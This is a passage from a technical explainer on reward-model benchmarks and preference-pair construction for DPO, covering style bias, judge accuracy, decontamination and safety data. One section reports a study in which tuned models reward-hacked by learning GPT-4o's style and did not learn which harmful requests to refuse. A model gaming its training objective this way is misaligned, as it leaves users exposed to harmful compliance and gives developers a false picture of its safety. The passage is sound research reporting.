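Many benchmarks take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o for both responses in most pairs. In one example, the right response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the right response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a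 longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "easy" comparisons the right response has the richer style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong response has the richer style. A judge that always chose the richer style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

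Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average on RM-Bench in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Hard accuracy alone can be misleading, because a model biased towards plain answers does well on hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests such a bias.

The safety part of RM-Bench does not fully control for authorship, because for 284 harmful requests GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful response. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety and between 54.5% and 69.5% on the other parts. The difference in authorship may explain little of this gap, since refusals and compliant responses are also easy to tell apart by their content.

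*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one right response against three wrong ones in most of its 1,865 cases, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. In the Focus subset, which follows LLMBar's method, a language model slightly rewrites each prompt, and responses to the rewritten prompts become the wrong answers. The Ties subset contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. A preference pair that marks "red" as better than "green" would instead train the model to widen the gap between two right answers.

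Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested reward models and judges on all three benchmarks.

| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 64.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 64.7% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 71.8% | 64.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0% | 74.7% | 81.1% |
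| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 78.2% | 82.6% |

The older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and the newer 3-billion-parameter one score almost the same on RewardBench but differ by 16 points on RM-Bench. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model resists being swayed by style.

As of mid-2025, the best reward model on RewardBench 2 was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. It scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. General-purpose judges did worse on Focus, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 86.2%. These models are more than a year old, and newer judges may do better.

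### One pair, several judges

Suppose the cube pair enters a pipeline in which a judge model scores responses from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented.

| Judge or rule | Score for "96" | Score for the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 5 | 2 | The pair enters with the right label and counts as easy by score gap |
| Fooled judge | 3 | 4.5 | The pair enters with the labels reversed |
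| Unsure judge, minimum gap of 0.5 | 4 | 4.2 | The filter removes the pair |
| Limit on length differences | Any | Any | The filter removes the pair |

If the judge prefers the wrong answer, training makes the model less likely to give the correct one, "96". The reversed pair can also keep a large weight, as wrongly labeled pairs do under DPO. Xiao and Aranguri traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 partly to pairs with labels reversed in this way.

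Whether adversarial pairs help or harm overall depends on how often the judge labels them correctly. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight. If a judge labels a share $p$ correctly and its errors are spread evenly over the pairs, the net push towards the right responses is proportional to

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

At GPT-4's accuracy of 73.1%, reversed labels cancel more than half the benefit, leaving a net push of 0.46 toward the correct responses. At ChatGPT's accuracy of 32.0%, the net push is −0.36, so training on these pairs would teach the model to prefer the wrong responses.

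Removing uncertain labels may not help much. Zeng and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4's verdicts were right 73.1% of the time, and its two verdicts agreed on 89.0% of pairs. It was therefore right in both orders on 67.6% of pairs and wrong in both on 21.4%. A filter that removes only the pairs with conflicting verdicts would keep that 21.4%.

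| Judge, plain prompt | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict depends on order | Accuracy after removing inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.6% | 21.4% | 11.0% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 9% | 45% | 46% | 17% |

Removing the inconsistent pairs raises GPT-4's label accuracy by only 3 points, because most of its errors are consistent. The same step lowers ChatGPT's accuracy from 32% to 17%. A score-gap filter could fail for the same reason, since a judge that prefers the wrong response can also score it well above the right one.

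A better prompt helps more. Adding a few explicit rules, including one to check first whether the response follows the instruction, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%. Also asking it to explain its reasoning lowered accuracy to 76.6%, because the explanations often favoured the more polished response. *The Comparative Trap* (2024), which tested on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, reports that comparing two responses side by side can also strengthen a judge's biases. Scoring each response separately might therefore reverse fewer labels.

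### Keeping test cases out of training

A model trained on the LLMBar benchmark could score well on it by reproducing memorized answers. To prevent this, developers remove any training text that matches the benchmark, a step called decontamination.

Malik and colleagues checked the prompts in their benchmark, RewardBench 2, against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. They used the decontamination tools released with Tülu 3 in 2024. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots.

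The Skywork preference dataset has about 80,000 pairs, and reward models trained on it ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. The first version contained prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, so Skywork AI released a cleaned version, v0.2.

The clean-up made little difference on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 73.1% with the first version of the data and 71.8% with the second, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% and 75.3%. But on RM-Bench, the smaller model's published score fell from 70.1% to 64.7%. RM-Bench and RewardBench both draw prompts from AlpacaEval and from the same collection of refusal tests, so the overlap may have inflated the first score. The drop could also have come from differences in how the two RM-Bench tests were run, since different teams ran them, or from the removal of useful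 training pairs.

Removing exact matches does not make RewardBench independent of the training data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated more weakly for outside models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that some outside models may have been fitted to the first version.

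Some researchers now use part of a benchmark for development and the rest for testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) takes 100 cases from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 to develop written guidance for a judge model, then tests the judge on the remaining 1,263. Because the guidance comes from cases built the same way as the test cases, improvement on the test may partly reflect familiarity with how RewardBench 2's wrong answers are made.

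### New pairs that imitate the tests

A developer can train a model to resist misleading responses without using any test case. The Skywork data, for example, includes OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 pairs whose rejected responses look well written but contain specific errors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the responses, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. If developers instruct a model to insert an error, they know which response is wrong before any judge evaluates the pair, so reversed labels are less likely.

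Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, also increased the share of such pairs by removing others. They started with about 378,000 pairs, 93% of them from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets. Cutting the total to 81,973 raised the share from OffsetBias from about 2% to 10%. Each OffsetBias pair kept its ordinary loss, but the model trained on such pairs more than four times as often.

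Liu and colleagues chose their safety data more deliberately. WildGuardMix contains ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which make a request's purpose harder to recognise. The chosen response is a refusal when the request is harmful, but when it is harmless, a helpful answer is chosen and a refusal is rejected. An early version of the reward model already ranked most of the ordinary pairs correctly, so they dropped the ordinary pairs and concentrated on the adversarial ones. The final dataset has 6,709 WildGuardMix pairs, 8% of the total.

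WildGuardMix and LLMBar use "adversarial" differently. In WildGuardMix, the hard part is recognising the purpose of the request. Once a judge has done that, it can easily tell a refusal from compliance. The cube pair has a simple prompt, but its responses are hard to judge. A method that finds small differences between responses could therefore miss the WildGuardMix pairs altogether.

### Filters that remove hard cases

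Three common rules can remove adversarial pairs even when nobody has targeted them.

A minimum score gap removes any pair the judge is unsure about, partly for a mathematical reason. Tsai and colleagues study a method whose full loss would train the model to predict the probability that one response beats the other. If the chosen response almost always wins, that probability is close to 1 and the simpler DPO loss approximates the full loss well. The gap requirement would exclude the cube pair if the judge had doubts about it.

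Pairing the best response with the worst can leave out harder comparisons. Suppose a model answers the cube question five times. The best answer will probably give 96 with clear working, and the worst might be confused as well as wrong. These two make a valid pair, but style and correctness favour the same response, as in RM-Bench's easy comparisons. The three unused responses may include both a plain right answer and a polished wrong one.

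Limits on length differences can also remove useful pairs. LLM-jp-4's length ratio limit of 1.5 would exclude the cube pair, which teaches a model that a short answer can be better than a long one. The limit applies whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter, although only pairs with a longer preferred answer encourage longer answers.

These rules can sometimes favour narrower score gaps, as with the Magpie pairs in the Skywork data. Each pair contains the best and worst of five responses, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues ranked the pairs by the average of their two scores and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in code and the top 10% elsewhere. A strong rejected response raises the average, so a pair scored 9 and 7 out of 10 (average 8) would rank above a pair scored 10 and 3 (average 6.5).

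### Searching for more hard cases

The second generation of Skywork reward models uses its own errors to decide which data to add. Liu and colleagues keep a set of pairs that people have checked carefully. They run the current reward model on these pairs and note $p$, the probability that it gives to the correct label. For each pair, they then retrieve up to $k$ similar pairs from a large unverified pool:

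$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the reward model scores the formula above "96", the rule adds eight pairs similar to the cube pair. If the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.6, the rule adds four, and at 0.95 it adds only one. DPO's gradient weight also falls as the model gives the correct ranking a higher probability. But this rule adds new examples instead of strengthening the update from an old one, so the model is less likely to memorise a particular pair.

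Several language models also recheck the label of each new pair after seeing similar examples that people have labelled, and the pipeline combines their judgments. Without this step, a search for pairs like those the model gets wrong would collect many mislabelled pairs. Liu and colleagues repeated the process eight times and gathered about one million pairs. A later stage without human labelling expanded the training set to 26 million pairs.

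The resulting models did far better on RM-Bench than the earlier Skywork model (see the table of scores). But their training set was also more than 300 times as large, and people had checked part of it more carefully, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from searching for hard cases.

### Safety pairs that teach the wrong difference

Easy pairs can fail when the easiest difference to learn is not the intended one. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in safety training by changing who wrote the responses. They gave six models the same SFT, then tuned each with DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being tuned wrote every rejected one. In another, the model being tuned wrote all the responses, and a reward model selected the best and the worst.

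The table shows attack success rates, the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o gave the tuned model's answer the highest harmfulness rating. A lower rate means a safer model. The "pool" column shows results from tuning on pairs of the best and worst responses from eleven models, and the "original" column shows results from tuning on the dataset's own human-labelled pairs.

| Tuned model | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected | Pool of eleven models | Original pairs | Own responses only |
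|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 66% | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 39% | 41% | 29% |

Pairs with GPT-4o's responses gave every model a rate at least 29 points higher than pairs with the model's own responses. They were also easier to fit. A simple classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. With the model's own responses, the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped more, and the loss fell slowly.

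A low loss means that the pairs have almost stopped training the model. For a single pair, the gradient weight is

$$\sigma(-m) = 1 - e^{-\ell}$$

where $m$ is the implicit margin and $\ell$ is the loss. At a loss of 0.01, the weight is about 0.01. If the model can reach that point by learning to write more like GPT-4o, little gradient remains to teach it which requests to refuse.

Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model satisfies the training objective without learning the intended behaviour. They tested three features the model might have used, but did not identify the one it did. The tests were on Llama 2 7B, using safety pairs with chosen responses from the original dataset and rejected ones from the model. The rate was 51% initially, 49% with average lengths matched, 60% with formatting marks removed, and 53% with the relevance of the two responses matched.

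The labels may also be a problem. When GPT-4o's response is always the chosen one, the label depends on which model wrote the response, even if the model's own answer was equally safe. If both responses refuse, DPO pushes down the probability of the model's own refusal. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of refusals could make a model refuse less often. This could explain part of the result even if the model didn't learn a stylistic shortcut.

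The advantage of a model's own responses over the pool depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword-based attack success rate, on which the pool did at least as well as the model's own responses for all six models. The pairs with GPT-4o's responses still did worse than the model's own responses for five of the six. The results include no attack success rates from before DPO, so they do not show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

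When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from UltraFeedback prompts, average scores on five general tests gave little sign of a problem, varying by at most 2 points for each model. These averages can hide larger changes on individual tests. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when tuned on the GPT-4o pairs, compared with 47% when tuned on the original pairs, but its TruthfulQA score was 11 points higher with the GPT-4o pairs.

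Always preferring the stronger model's response can also limit gains in conversation. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, the full method could prefer the tuned model's response to the one from its teacher, GPT-4o, so knowing which model wrote a response no longer revealed which was better. Variants that accepted only pairs won by the teacher, or that left out other parts of the method, scored 6 to 10 points lower in length-controlled win rate.

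### Do adversarial pairs improve the tuned model?

Adversarial training pairs probably make reward models more resistant to misleading responses, but the models in the published comparisons differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. RM-Bench includes two reward models based on Llama 3, the OffsetBias model and FsfairX.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
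| OffsetBias | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |

The OffsetBias model scored 6.9 points higher when the wrong response had the richer style and 1.9 points lower when the right one did. Training against style bias should produce this pattern, since a model that ignores style loses a helpful clue on easy comparisons. A controlled test would train the same model twice, once with the OffsetBias pairs and once with the same number of ordinary pairs in their place.

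In a more controlled comparison of whole datasets, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting points on the Tülu 3 preference data, the Skywork data or both. The Skywork data helped most with Focus and safety, which fits its use of OffsetBias and adversarial safety prompts. The Tülu data was better for factual accuracy. The combined data gave the best average with every starting model, so adding data aimed at misleading cases did not lower overall accuracy, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

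A better reward model does not always produce a better language model. The RM-Bench study by Liu and colleagues compared four language models trained by reinforcement learning with different reward models. Higher reward-model accuracy on hard cases was correlated with less style bias in the language model, but four models are too few to establish the relationship.

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with 17 reward models, using each to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the SFT version averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while the version tuned with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced language models that performed about as well as the DPO version. Some higher-scoring reward models gave worse results because they came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts. In reinforcement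 learning, a reward model's close match with the model being tuned can therefore matter more than a few extra points on hard cases.
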